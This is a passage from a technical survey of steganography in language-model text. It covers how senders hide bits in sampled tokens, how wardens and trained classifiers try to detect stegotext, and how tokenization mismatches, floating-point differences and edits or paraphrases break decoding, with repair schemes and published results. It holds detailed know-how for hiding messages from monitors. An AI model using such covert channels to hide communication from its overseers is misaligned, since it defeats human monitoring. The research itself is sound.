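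Ordinary sampling up to the model's end token hides where the message ends, but if the message is too long for one answer, the sender still has to spread it over several texts. On Llama 3, a 128-bit message needs about 190 tokens, while the natural answer to a question may be a single sentence.

Fleshman's coder lets the model end each text naturally, but the number of texts can still depend on the key. In tests with 32-bit messages posted as comments on news articles, 37 of 600 messages needed a second comment. A sender who adds comments only when necessary could therefore give the warden an advantage of up to 0.06. Always posting two comments would remove this leak, and two would have been enough for all 600 messages.

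### What counts as ordinary text

Matching one kind of text perfectly offers little protection if others on the channel send another kind. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested iMEC on GPT-2 limited to its 40 most likely tokens, so iMEC's perfect security there is relative to text with the same limit. If others sample from the whole vocabulary, the absence of rarer tokens is a clue that a text hides a message. In the four-token example, only 0.5% of ordinary 50-token texts contain no D, but every text from a sender who drops D would contain none.

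Truncation is harmless if everyone else uses the same limit. In that case, a sender who uses the whole vocabulary would stand out.

The model's number format can also help a warden detect hidden messages. Some senders run the model in 64-bit arithmetic to help the receiver reproduce its probabilities, while most people use a 16-bit format. Fleshman shows that a warden who has both versions can compare how likely each comment is under each version and, with enough comments, tell which version the sender used.

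The largest gap may still be between model text and human writing. Fleshman's sender posts comments under news articles, and if the other commenters write their own, a warden only has to recognise machine-written text.

Yan and Murawaki's tests with human readers do not address this problem. Three people judged which of 250 stegotexts and 250 covertexts were machine-written with hidden information. They were right between 47% and 51% of the time, depending on the model. But the covertexts were also model output, so the readers never had to tell stegotext from human writing. The perplexity comparison, which measures how predictable each text is to a language model, has the same limitation. With GPT-2, the median perplexity was 81 for covertext and 83 for rotation range coding.

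### What trained detectors can and cannot find

Researchers often support their proofs by training a classifier to separate stegotext from covertext. Yan and Murawaki fine-tuned three versions of BERT and RoBERTa, language models that read text instead of generating it, to detect *SparSamp* and rotation range coding. They generated 5,000 pairs of texts for each model and scheme. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 47.6% to 52.6%, about what guessing would achieve. The two texts in each pair had the same number of tokens, so the classifiers could not use length to tell them apart.

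*Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* trained detectors on 1,000 stegotexts and 1,000 covertexts. The detectors scored between 52% and 54% on Meteor, with a spread of two to four points. If Meteor had a divergence of 0.04 bits per token that a warden could see, a good test should do far better on texts of a few hundred tokens. Either the true divergence is smaller on these models, or the detectors are too weak to find it.

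Fleshman shows how weak such detectors can be by including a coder with a known flaw, arithmetic coding at 12 bits. The results are areas under the curve (AUC), the chance that a detector rates a random stegotext as more suspicious than a random covertext, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| RoBERTa's task | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEALTH against ordinary text | 0.503 | 0.498 | 0.507 |
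| 12-bit arithmetic coding against ordinary text | 0.515 | 0.585 | 0.570 |

RoBERTa did not reliably detect the flawed coder on Gemma and had only limited success on the other two models. Two of three older classifiers never detected it. These tests used 200 flawed texts per model, compared with 2,000 for STEALTH, which partly explains the weak results.

Detectors that had access to the sender's model did better. Fleshman gave them each token's probability and rank, the entropy at each step and the length of the text. These detectors identified text from the flawed 12-bit coder on all three models, with an AUC of up to 0.67, but could not distinguish STEALTH's output from ordinary text. The missing-tail test, which looks for one specific flaw, scored the 12-bit coder at up to 385 standard deviations from normal.

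A classifier that reads only the words can therefore miss a flaw that is obvious to a warden who has the model. A score near 50% rules out crude distortions that the classifier can learn, but it may hide a small advantage over chance that would help a warden who collects many texts. A detector that is right 52% of the time is almost useless on one text. But if one person wrote 5,600 texts and the detector's errors were independent, the same accuracy would be three standard deviations from chance.

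## Why can decoding fail when nobody has touched the text?

The proofs and capacity figures for these coders assume that the receiver works with exactly the same tokens and probabilities as the sender. But the channel carries text rather than tokens, so the receiver may split the text differently, and the receiver's computer may calculate slightly different probabilities. Either mismatch can destroy the message even if the warden reads the text without changing it.

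### One text, two sequences of tokens

A tokenizer splits text into tokens. Its vocabulary contains many common strings both whole and in parts, such as "weekend", "week" and "end". The tokenizer always encodes the word "weekend" as the single token, which is called the canonical split. But a model that samples token by token can also produce "week" followed by "end".

Jiang illustrates this with a text that begins "I'll call you this". To keep the numbers simple, we can use the four tokens of the running example as the candidates for the next word: "week" (0.45), "weekend" (0.30), "morning" (0.15) and "evening" (0.10). A sender using Meteor picks "week", which sends one bit, and then happens to pick "end", so the text reads "I'll call you this weekend".

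The receiver's tokenizer returns "weekend", whose interval straddles one half, so the receiver records no bits. The sender used two masks for this word and the receiver only one, so the receiver applies the wrong mask to every later token and decodes the rest of the message as random bits. Arithmetic coding also fails, because the sender's interval is 0 to 0.45 and the receiver's is 0.45 to 0.75.

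The receiver's copy of the model then continues from a different sequence of tokens, so its later predictions differ too. The difference is usually small. Feng and colleagues collected 1,000 ambiguous cases for each of two models and compared the next-token distributions after the competing splits. The median Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.003. But the sender and receiver must use identical intervals, so even a small difference can make decoding fail.

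Qi, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* that error-correcting codes help little against token mismatches, because a single mismatch corrupts everything after it. The sender could avoid the problem by sending token numbers instead of text, but a message made of numbers would look suspicious.

### How often it happens

In *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, Yan and Murawaki (2025) used arithmetic coding to hide 128-bit messages in text from three models of about 7 billion parameters. Extraction failed for about 10% of messages with Llama-2 in English, 7% with Qwen2.5 in Chinese and 5% with Swallow in Japanese.

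They also sampled 1,000 ordinary texts of each length and checked how often the tokenizer returned a different split:

| Tokens in the text | Llama-2, English | Qwen2.5, Chinese | Swallow, Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.9% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| 100 | 17.7% | 18.1% | 9.6% |
| 400 | 53.0% | 66.4% | 34.2% |

In every test, fewer than 0.6% of the tokens were inconsistent, but one inconsistent token is enough to lose the message, so longer texts are more likely to fail to decode.

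Jiang found the same problem in newer models. Without a repair, 19 of 600 messages failed on Llama-3.2-3B in English, 21 of 600 on Qwen3-4B in Chinese and 48 of 600 on llm-jp-3-3.7b in Japanese. In 48 of these 88 failures, the decoder finished normally but returned wrong bits, so a receiver without some kind of checksum would not notice the error. In another 26, decoding stopped because the new split contained a token outside the shortlist of likely tokens. In the remaining 14, the tokenizer merged the end of the prompt with the beginning of the stegotext. With 1,024-bit messages, 10 of 45 texts failed.

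Ordinary software settings can also make decoding fail. One widely used library cleans up the spaces around punctuation by default. Jiang had to turn this setting off because it changed the text, and therefore how the text was split into tokens.

### Removing the clashing tokens

One family of repairs never offers the sender two tokens that could be confused. Nozaki and Murawaki's filter from 2022 drops every candidate that forms the beginning of another candidate. In the example, it drops "week". Yan, Yang and Song's filter from 2023 instead keeps the compatible set of tokens with the greatest total probability, so it drops "weekend". Each filter then rescales what remains:

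| Token | Model | 2022 filter | Maximum-weight filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| week | 0.45 | 0 | 0.64 |
| weekend | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0 |
| morning | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.21 |
| evening | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Divergence (bits, stegotext first) | 0 | 0.86 | 0.51 |

The receiver can now always find the right token, but a warden can look for words that never appear. The 2022 filter is especially likely to remove short common words such as "a", because "a" is the beginning of "an". On Llama-2 limited to its 256 most likely tokens, Qi and colleagues measured an average perplexity of 64 with this filter, against 4.6 without it. The maximum-weight filter lowered perplexity to 3.5, which is not an improvement because the text is then more predictable than ordinary samples.

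(Published divergences for these filters are hard to compare. Qi and colleagues put the model's distribution first, which should give infinity whenever a filter removes a token. Their maximum for the 2022 filter is close to 98.6 in every test, which suggests that the program replaced zero probabilities with a tiny number.)

Yan and Murawaki proposed a less strict filter, stepwise verification. For each candidate token, both sides append it to the text so far, run the tokenizer on the result, and drop the candidate if the split changes. This keeps both "week" and "weekend" and drops "end" only if the sender has just written "week". Among the 64 most likely tokens, candidates that change the split had 0.18% of the probability in English and 1.8% in Chinese.

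The distortion still adds up. Jiang measured divergences of 0.005 bits per token in English and 0.06 in Chinese, which come to about 2.5 and 30 bits over 500 tokens. Some of the distortion is also unnecessary, because later tokens can restore the original split. Yan and Murawaki found that this happened for 88% of the risky tokens that Qwen2.5 produced in Chinese. Many of them held only part of a character, which the next token completed. The figure was only 9% for Llama-2 in English.

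The sender could instead check the finished text and start again with new randomness if the tokenizer returns a different split. Jiang calculates what this costs. If a share *r* of texts fail the check, the accepted token sequences follow the model's distribution with the failures cut out, and their divergence from it is

$$D = -\log_2(1-r)$$

This is between 0.05 and 0.12 bits per message for the failure rates of 3% to 8% in the 128-bit tests, and reaches 0.74 bits for 1,024-bit messages, where up to 40% of texts failed. These are upper limits, because the warden sees only the text, not the tokens. The receiver also has to work out which attempt to decode.

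### Drawing from a shared pool

Qi and colleagues' SyncPool method keeps every candidate token and leaves its probability unchanged. The sender and receiver both group the candidates into pools, putting any token that is the beginning of another in the same pool as the longer token. The sender uses the message to choose a pool and a random number from the shared key to choose a token within it.

In the example, "week" and "weekend" form a pool with probability 0.75, while "morning" and "evening" stand alone. If the message selects the pool, the shared random number picks "week" 60% of the time and "weekend" 40%, so "week" still appears with its usual probability, 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45. A receiver who sees text beginning with "week" knows which pool the sender chose and uses the same random number to find the token. Qi and colleagues prove that the method is computationally secure if the underlying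 coder and the pseudorandom generator are.

Only the choice of pool carries message bits. It has 1.05 bits of entropy here, compared with 1.78 for the choice of token.

The loss can be much greater in practice. In many tokenizers, a word's token includes the space before it, and a bare space is also a token. Suppose the model gives the bare space a probability of 1% and the four words share the other 99%. All four words begin with that space, so all five tokens fall into a single pool. The sender then has no choice of pool, so the token carries none of the hidden message.

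A larger vocabulary can therefore reduce capacity. When Qi and colleagues raised the number of candidates from 16 to 256 on Llama-2, Discop's rate rose from 1.30 to 1.81 bits per token without a repair, but fell from 1.00 to 0.39 with the SyncPool repair.

Chinese text loses less entropy when the number of candidates is limited, because common characters take three bytes each and none is the beginning of another. Jiang found that the choice of pool kept at least 84% of the entropy on Qwen3 with up to 1,024 candidates. The share drops to 40.5% with the full vocabulary, which also includes tokens for single bytes. Many characters start with the same byte, so these tokens merge their pools.

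### Keeping several splits open

Look-ahead Sync, a method by Feng and colleagues, recovers most of the lost capacity by delaying the choice of token within a pool. The message again determines the pool, "week" and "weekend", but the sender and receiver do not draw a token from it immediately. They keep "weekend" as a candidate with a probability of 0.4, run the model on "week", and divide the other 0.6 among its possible continuations. At the next step, the message can determine whether the text has "weekend" or a continuation such as "week" followed by a comma, which the receiver can tell apart.

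The shared random number is now needed only to choose between splits that spell the same string, such as "weekend" and "week" plus "end". Little is lost there, because the model's predictions after such splits are very similar.

With Discop sampling from Llama 3's 128 most likely tokens, Look-ahead Sync carried 2.66 bits per token, compared with 2.82 without a repair and 0.95 with SyncPool. But the two sides had to run the model about 2.4 times for each token of the final text, or about 1.5 times for Chinese text on Qwen2.5.

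A method that Yan, Song and Yang published in 2024 leaves the sender's choices unchanged and has the receiver try the possible ways of splitting the text into tokens until one fits. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *ReTokSync*, timed it on Llama-3.1-8B with texts of 100 tokens. With 32 candidates per step, hiding and recovering a message took 15 seconds instead of 5. With 128 candidates, it took more than seven minutes. Yan and colleagues say the method does not guarantee correct decoding.

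### Resetting after a mismatch

ReTokSync observes that mismatches are rare and that most of the errors they cause come afterwards, because the sender and receiver are out of step. After each token, the sender runs the tokenizer on the text so far, as the receiver will. If the resulting tokens differ from the ones the sender generated, the sender decodes them as the receiver would and continues from the point in the message that the receiver will have reached. The receiver may get a bit or two wrong at the mismatched word, but later tokens decode normally.

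In tests by Wang and colleagues, between 0.03% and 0.2% of message bits were wrong. Running time increased by less than 2% in English and by 6% to 19% in Chinese.

A single wrong bit can still ruin a compressed message or an encryption key, so Wang and colleagues have the sender transmit a list of corrections after every ten texts, using SyncPool as a second channel. For ten texts of 100 tokens, the list averaged 10 to 30 bits, depending on the model and the number of candidates. The receiver recovered every message with these corrections, but had to wait for the extra text that carries them.

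Wang and colleagues report zero divergence, but the published algorithm seems to allow a small divergence for two reasons. First, after a mismatch, the model continues from "weekend", whereas ordinary sampling would continue from "week" and "end". Second, the reset can move the random number generator back. If the coder uses one random number per token, as basic Discop does, it picks the token after "weekend" with the same number that picked "end". That number is no longer uniform once "end" has appeared. Meteor's masks prevent this kind of leak, which a step-by-step comparison of probabilities would not reveal. Since fewer than 1% of tokens cause a mismatch, both effects should be small.

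### Why one token history costs entropy

Jiang asks how much capacity a repair has to give up if the tokens must follow the model's distribution exactly, decoding must never fail, and the receiver must keep a single token history. Keeping a single history means the receiver runs the model only on tokens it has already identified. SyncPool meets all three conditions, while Look-ahead Sync doesn't meet the last one because it uses several histories.

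Suppose that, with a particular key, the sender could choose either the token "week" or the token "weekend" at some step. Suppose also that the model nearly always follows "week" with "end" and then continues with the same words as it does after "weekend". Both choices can then produce the same text. A receiver who has run the model only on the earlier tokens cannot tell which token the sender chose, so the receiver must give the same answer in both cases and is wrong in one. Reading ahead does not help, because the rest of the text is also the same.

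A scheme that works for every model therefore can't allow both "week" and "weekend" under one key. For each key, the tokens the sender may choose have to be prefix-free, meaning that none is the beginning of another. Both words must still appear with their usual frequencies, so some keys have to allow "week" and others "weekend". Because the key determines whether the token ends at "week", that choice can't encode any of the message.

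Jiang calls the entropy of these decisions the stop entropy:

$$H_{\text{stop}} = \sum_v M(v)\,h(q_v)$$

The sum runs over every candidate *v* that is the beginning of another candidate. *M(v)* is the total probability of *v* and all the candidates that begin with it, and *q_v* is *v*'s own share of that total. *h(q_v)* is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice in which "yes" has probability *q_v*.

In the example, only "week" is the beginning of another candidate. Its *M* is 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75 and its *q* is 0.45/0.75 = 0.6. A choice with odds of 60 to 40 has 0.97 bits of entropy, so

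$$H_{\text{stop}} = 0.75 \times 0.97 \approx 0.73 \text{ bits}$$

Jiang proves that no scheme meeting the three conditions can carry more than the entropy of the next string minus the stop entropy, here 1.78 − 0.73 = 1.05 bits. (The bound uses strings because no receiver of plain text can separate two tokens with the same spelling. Such tokens accounted for less than 0.0001 bits per step in the tests.)

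### Coin projection

Coin projection reaches this bound. Before the coder picks a token, sender and receiver use the shared key to toss a biased coin for every candidate that is the beginning of another. The coin for "week" lands on "stop" with probability 0.6. In that case "weekend" drops out and "week" takes over its probability. If the coin lands on "go on", "week" drops out instead:

| Token | Stop (60% of keys) | Go on (40% of keys) | Average |
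|---|---|---|---|
| week | 0.75 | 0 | 0.45 |
| weekend | 0 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| morning | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| evening | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The sender then applies any coder that preserves the distribution to the three remaining tokens. A receiver who sees a text beginning with "weekend" tosses the same coin. If it lands on "stop", the token must be "week", and "end" belongs to the next step. If it lands on "go on", the token must be "weekend". The receiver never runs the tokenizer, so the split it would return doesn't matter.

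The warden doesn't know the coins and sees the average in the last column, which matches the model.

With these four tokens, coin projection and SyncPool both carry 1.05 bits. When the bare space is added with a probability of 1%, SyncPool carries nothing. Coin projection tosses a coin for the space, which lands on "go on" 99% of the time and leaves the step unchanged, so it still carries an average of 0.99 × 1.05, or about 1.04 bits.

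SyncPool gives up the choice among the words in a pool, while coin projection gives up only the decisions about where a token ends. Jiang proves that coin projection leaves the coder at least as much entropy as SyncPool does, whatever the coins. Any other scheme that reaches the bound must be equivalent to coin projection, except in how the coins for unrelated words depend on one another.

### Results on three models

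Jiang measured stop entropy at 7.2% to 9.0% of the string entropy in English, Chinese and Japanese, whether the model used 16 candidates or its full vocabulary. Stop entropy can be this high even though at most 11 tokens in 1,000 differed from the canonical split, because the sender has to settle where a token ends before anyone can know whether the later text will cause confusion. For example, after "I'll call you this", "week" followed by "end" had a probability of 8 in a million on the actual model, but the decision about whether to end the token at "week" still accounted for 0.21 of that step's 5.62 bits.

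Most of the stop entropy comes from complete words that can also begin longer ones, such as "a" and "the". In English, the bare space caused only 9% of the stop entropy, because the model rarely writes a space as a separate token, but it caused 62% of the additional loss in SyncPool.

In the main tests, Jiang hid 100 messages of 128 bits in each setting, using arithmetic coding. With the full vocabulary, the results were:

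| Model and repair | Bits per token | Utilization | Tokens for 128 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, English: none | 3.22 | 96.8% | 40 |
| Llama-3.2, English: SyncPool | 0.50 | 12.9% | 256 |
| Llama-3.2, English: coin projection | 2.67 | 88.1% | 48 |
| Qwen3, Chinese: none | 3.78 | 96.3% | 34 |
| Qwen3, Chinese: SyncPool | 1.74 | 43.3% | 74 |
| Qwen3, Chinese: coin projection | 3.57 | 93.6% | 36 |
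| llm-jp-3, Japanese: none | 3.61 | 98.3% | 35 |
| llm-jp-3, Japanese: SyncPool | 1.34 | 33.3% | 96 |
| llm-jp-3, Japanese: coin projection | 3.59 | 89.5% | 36 |

The last column is 128 divided by the rate. Both repairs recovered every message that the sender finished within 512 tokens. In English, five of the 100 SyncPool messages did not finish within that limit, and one more produced bytes that do not form valid text. All the coin-projection messages finished.

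The advantage is small when the sender uses few candidates. In English, with the 16 most likely tokens as candidates, utilization was 56.7% for coin projection and 47.6% for SyncPool. But a sender can't choose a short list just to suit SyncPool, because the text has to match what other people on the channel send.

Coin projection runs the model once per token. With the full English vocabulary, the model took 18 milliseconds per token, and working out the remaining candidates took another 28. Across all settings, coin projection's utilization was typically 92% of what the same coder achieved without a repair. Look-ahead Sync, which needs extra model runs, kept between 94% and nearly 100% of the unrepaired rate in Feng and colleagues' tests. The conditions differed, but the extra runs seem to increase capacity by only a few percent.

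Jiang's bound applies only to schemes that are exact and error-free for every model that gives each token a nonzero probability. The proof uses a model that nearly always writes "end" after "week", which no real model does. A scheme designed only for models that rarely produce unusual splits could lose less. A model that never produced them would need no repair, but altering a public model this way would change the distribution the letter has to match.

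A scheme could also tolerate a small risk of failure. Alkaid, a 2026 scheme built to survive edits, treats a wrong split into tokens as one more edit. Jiang's tests used models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Larger models in the same families use the same tokenizers, but their stop entropy will depend on their predictions.

### The same model on two computers

A receiver can identify every token correctly and still fail to recover the message if the sender's and receiver's computers calculate different probabilities. The probabilities can differ because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, because each sum rounds back down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and adding that to 1.00 gives 1.01 after rounding.

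A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every step. The order in which it adds them can depend on the graphics processor, the software and the number of texts the machine processes together. Two people with identical copies of a model can therefore get probabilities that differ in their last digits.

Arithmetic coding is especially sensitive to small numerical errors. A 128-bit message ends in an interval about 2⁻¹²⁸ wide, and every later interval lies inside the first one. If the receiver's boundary for the first token is off by one part in ten million, the final interval moves by a similar amount, and only about the first 23 bits of the message are reliable.

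Meteor fails differently, losing bits from the middle of the message while the later tokens still decode. For example, the sender's interval for a token might run from 0.25 to exactly 0.5, so that every number in it begins with 01 in binary. If the receiver's upper end is slightly above 0.5, the numbers no longer share a first digit, and the receiver records no bits for that token instead of two.

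The repairs for tokenization add another weak point because they depend on shared random choices. In coin projection, the two sides get different results from a coin toss if the random number falls between their two values of *q*, and the chance of this equals the difference between those values. If the values differed by 0.0001 for one relevant coin per token, a 500-token text would have about a 5% chance of at least one disagreement.

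Rounding the probabilities before using them removes most differences between the sender's and receiver's values, but two nearly equal values can still round differently. To three decimals, 0.4495001 rounds to 0.450 and 0.4494999 rounds to 0.449. Coarse rounding can also reduce the probabilities of rare tokens to zero, and the absence of those tokens can expose a sender.

Yan and colleagues list this problem, which they call computational indeterminism, among the field's open challenges. Most coders assume it does not occur. Feng and colleagues, for example, specify that every run of the model is deterministic. Jiang performs the coin-projection calculations in 64-bit arithmetic with a fixed order of additions, so both sides get identical results if the model's outputs are identical. But Jiang ran the model in a 16-bit format and did all the experiments on one workstation, so their perfect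 recovery does not show that two different machines would get the same results.

Even on one machine, processing tokens together can change the order of the model's additions. This affects a faster receiver that Jiang considers, which guesses the canonical split and checks a whole block of tokens in one run. It works only if sender and receiver use the same fixed arrangement. Jiang points to recent systems for reproducible inference, including BlockLock, which fixes the shape of each batch, and CoRun, which relies on padding.

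Fleshman's STEALTH instead tolerates small differences between the two copies of the model. Running the model in 64-bit arithmetic also makes disagreements rarer, but it risks exposing the sender.

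## What survives when the text is edited or rewritten?

A warden who can't find hidden messages can still try to destroy them by changing every text that passes. One changed token is often enough, because the receiver's model then has a different context from the sender's and gives different probabilities for the tokens that follow.

### What one changed token does

The damage from an edit depends on when the receiver can determine each bit. Yan and colleagues class Meteor and Discop as stream coders, and iMEC, SparSamp and rotation range coding as block coders.

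In arithmetic coding, changing a token leaves intact the bits settled by the tokens before it. The earlier example sent a message beginning 1011000011 as B, C, A, C. Suppose the warden changes the last C to B. The receiver still recovers 101, because the first three tokens settled those bits and every later interval lies inside theirs. But the receiver's interval is now 0.684 to 0.690, which doesn't contain the message, and later tokens can only narrow it further. An insertion or deletion has the same effect. On GPT-2, where 128 bits take about 22 tokens, an edit to the eleventh leaves a little under 60 correct bits, and the receiver can't tell where they end.

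With Meteor, changing a token can also make the receiver read the wrong number of bits. In the Meteor example, B carried no bits, C carried 01 and A carried 1. If the warden changes B to A, the receiver reads 1011 instead of 011, and every later bit shifts by one place. With a real model, the later intervals change too, so the receiver gets both the number of bits in each token and their values wrong. Inserting or deleting a token misaligns the masks with the tokens, as splitting the text into the wrong tokens does.

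An iMEC receiver keeps the blocks that were certain before the edit. In the two-bit example, the message was 10 and the first token was A. If the warden changes A to C, the receiver becomes certain that the message is 11, because no other value produces C. Later tokens cannot correct this, since a value with zero probability stays at zero. The sender's and receiver's beliefs then differ, so they may work on different blocks. Because the sender always works on the most uncertain block, few blocks are finished early, and an edit in the first half of the text can probably spoil most of the blocks.

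In rotation range coding, the receiver decodes only at the end. In the method's example, the tokens A and D carried the message 11 (1011 in binary). If the warden changes A to B, the final interval runs from 11.52 to 12, and undoing the shifts gives 1.76. The receiver rounds this to 2 and reads 0010. An early edit can therefore lose the whole message. A late edit usually does less harm, because the tokens before it still confine the number to a small range, but the wraparound can split that range into two parts that are far apart.

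List decoding fails more abruptly. An edited token does not match the token drawn using the key for the true message, so the receiver deletes that message from the list of candidates.

### Why an ordinary error-correcting code does not help

An error-correcting code adds redundant bits so that the receiver can repair a limited number of wrong ones. The simplest code repeats each bit three times, and the receiver takes the majority value. This works when errors are isolated, but an edited stegotext decodes to nearly random bits after the edit. If the edit comes a tenth of the way through, about 45% of the bits are wrong. This receiver gets almost no information from the last nine tenths, so no code can recover a message much larger than what the first tenth carried.

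The sender can't count on a long intact opening either. If the warden changes 5% of the tokens at random, an average of 19 tokens come before the first change. Those 19 tokens carry about 13 bits on Llama 3 with list decoding.

A robust scheme therefore has to stop the error from spreading. The receiver must either read the bits without using the model's probabilities or repair each passage before moving on.

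### Reading the bits without the model

*Provably Robust and Secure Steganography in Asymmetric Resource Scenario* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme for a receiver who cannot run a large model and does not know the prompt. The sender picks each token through a series of choices between two options, *a* and *b*. The options divide the interval from 0 to 1 according to their probabilities, and a random number shared with the receiver selects the option whose part it falls in. The sender puts *a* first to send a 0 and *b* first to send a 1. Suppose *a* has a probability of 70%. If the random number is 0.2, sending a 0 gives *a* and sending a 1 gives *b*, so the result reveals the bit. If the number is 0.5, both orders give *a*, so the result does not reveal the bit.

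The receiver knows the random number but not the probabilities. The result is strong evidence about the bit when the number is near 0 or 1, and weak evidence when it is near 0.5. The receiver adds up this evidence over many tokens to decide one bit, so a few substituted tokens do little harm. An inserted or deleted token is more serious because the tokens after it no longer line up with their random numbers.

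Bai and colleagues claim that their scheme is computationally secure and the first practical one to withstand substitutions. In *STEAD*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured its rate at about 14 bits per 1,000 tokens, so a 128-bit message would need roughly 9,300 tokens.

Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, also let the receiver read bits straight from the text. Each token has a label, 0 or 1, and the sender picks tokens whose labels tend to match a chosen string of bits. In the four-token example, suppose A and B have the label 0 and C and D have the label 1, so the label 1 has a probability of 0.25. If the next bit of the string is 0, the sender picks A or B. If it is 1, the sender picks C or D half the time and A or B otherwise. All four tokens keep their usual probabilities if each bit of the string is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

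The labels match the string 75% of the time, so the text is a noisy copy of it even before the warden intervenes. A substituted word affects only its own label. An error-correcting code can therefore correct the errors, but an ordinary code would reveal that the text hides a message. With threefold repetition, for example, the labels in each group of three would agree too often. The sender could hide this pattern by encrypting the coded message, but both sides would then have to keep track of which key bits each text used.

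A pseudorandom code needs no such record, because its strings look random to anyone without the key, however many the warden collects. In Christ and Gunn's main construction, the key is a list of small sets of positions in the string. The sender chooses a random string in which every set contains an even number of ones, then flips some of the bits at random. The receiver counts the sets that still contain an even number of ones and compares the result with the roughly half expected in an unrelated string.

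Suppose each set has 10 positions and errors from all causes affect 10% of the bits. The probability that a set is even is then

$$\frac{1 + (1 - 2 \times 0.1)^{10}}{2} \approx 0.554$$

With 1,000 sets, the receiver would expect about 554 to be even instead of 500, a difference of more than three standard deviations. A warden who doesn't know the sets has to search for them. Christ and Gunn show that distinguishing the strings from random ones is hard under established cryptographic assumptions about noisy linear equations.

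The sets must be large enough that the warden can't find them by trying all the combinations, but small enough that errors don't obscure the signal. At the 25% error rate of the label example, sets of 10 would need a list of about 12 million members to give the same confidence, and the string has to be longer than the list.

Counting even sets only lets the receiver check whether the code is present. To send a message, Christ and Gunn use a series of these signals to send a short random seed. Both sides expand the seed into key bits, which hide a message encoded with an ordinary error-correcting code. For a long message, the seed takes up a negligible share of the text. Christ and Gunn prove that the message survives random substitutions at any fixed rate below one half, provided the text has enough entropy. Their result for deletions covers only a watermark, a signal that a text came from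 a particular model.

*Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (Golowich and Moitra, 2024) describes a scheme that withstands insertions, deletions and substitutions chosen by an adversary, up to a fixed share of the text. The scheme treats each token as the number of a position in the code string. The receiver checks which positions appear and ignores their order, so shifting the tokens does not prevent detection. The proof requires a vocabulary that grows with the desired level of security, and the scheme is again a watermark rather than a way to send a message.

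### Repairing the text while decoding

*Alkaid* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) has sender and receiver both run the model, but repairs the text block by block, with 20 tokens per block by default. Sender and receiver use the key to generate the same 32 candidates for the next block. They put any two candidates within six edits of each other in the same group, and each group represents some message bits. The sender picks the group that matches the message, then uses the key to pick a candidate within it.

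The receiver finds the candidate closest to the received text and reads the bits of that candidate's group. It then continues from the sender's original block instead of the edited one, so the model's context is correct again. Insertions and deletions move the start of the next block, and the receiver estimates this shift from the match.

Candidates in different groups are at least seven edits apart, so a block with up to three edits is still closest to the right group, provided the receiver knows where the block begins and ends. The distance is usually larger, averaging about 12 on Qwen2.5. In 10,000 trials at each error rate, the receiver recovered more than 99.6% of messages with up to 20% edits, 98.0% with 30% and 92.6% with 40%.

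These rates come from experiments, because the theorem promises much less. For a block of *n* tokens, an edit rate *e* and a grouping threshold *d*, it limits the chance of failure to

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(d-2en)^2}{2n}\right)$$

provided *d* is greater than 2*en*. With the default settings, this allows a 67% chance of failure at 5% edits and 41% with no edits at all. At 15%, the rate for which Cao and colleagues chose the settings, the theorem no longer applies.

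Alkaid's security claim is computational. Every candidate is an ordinary sample from the model, and uniform message bits make each one equally likely to be chosen. However, the published algorithm carries unused message bits over to the next block without a new mask. If a group occupies three of the four places under a prefix and the sender picks that group, the two bits after the prefix can take only three of their four values, so the next block starts with bits that are not quite uniform. The effect is probably small because the warden doesn't know the candidates, and fresh masks like Meteor's would remove it.

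STEAD uses a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills several of them at each step. Tokens filled in the same step do not depend on one another. STEAD hides the same bits in all of them, provided there are at least three and no token in any of their distributions has a probability above one half. The receiver takes a majority vote, restores any token the warden changed, and moves on to the next step. If a step carries no message, the key alone determines its tokens, so the receiver can restore those too. If an insertion or deletion has shifted the tokens, the receiver searches the neighbouring positions.

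Qi and colleagues prove computational security relative to the diffusion model's own output. Their robustness theorem requires the number of edits in the whole text to be less than half the number of message-carrying positions in the smallest step. If that step has three such positions, the theorem covers only one edit. Repetition also leaves most of the entropy unused. STEAD carried 84 bits per 1,000 tokens with the whole vocabulary, about 1% of what was available, and 33 bits when limited to the most likely tokens that make up 90% of the probability.

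Cao and colleagues compared the three schemes, running STEAD on a diffusion model and the other two on ordinary ones. The last column gives the share of messages that the receiver recovered exactly after synonyms had replaced up to 10% of the tokens:

| Scheme | Bits per token | Tokens for 128 bits | Encoding (bits per second) | Messages recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alkaid | 0.205 | 626 | 6.7 | 98.0% |
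| STEAD | 0.037 | 3,469 | 2.6 | 59.9% |
| Asymmetric-resource scheme | 0.014 | 9,412 | 0.26 | few |

A coder that used all the entropy of Alkaid's text but had no protection against edits would need about 111 tokens, so robustness makes the text between five and six times as long. Robustness also takes more computation, since both sides must generate 32 candidates for every block. The asymmetric-resource scheme is slow to encode but decodes 106 bits per second, because its receiver doesn't run a model.

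STEAD did better in tests by Qi and colleagues, who reported a correct rate above 80% after synonyms replaced 10% of the words. Cao and colleagues found that it recovered 26.5% of messages after random insertions, deletions and substitutions at a rate of 5%. They counted a message only if every bit was right, whereas Qi and colleagues probably counted individual bits.

### When the warden rewrites every sentence

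A synonym test leaves most words in place, but a paraphrase can replace nearly all of them. In Alkaid, the true candidate would then be hardly closer to the text than the receiver's other 31 candidates. Random token labels would not help either, because the labels of the new words would match the sender's bits only half the time, as in unrelated text.

Perry, Gupte and colleagues (2025) tested two schemes against paraphrase in *Robust Steganography from Large Language Models*. The first hides the message in word choice. Each message bit has its own key, and at each step the sender uses the keys of the bits that are 1 to make a secret set of tokens slightly more likely. The receiver recovers the bits by counting how often the text uses each key's favoured tokens. If a key raises the share of its favoured tokens from 50% to 53.7% wherever the sender applies it, a three-bit message needs about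 8,000 tokens.

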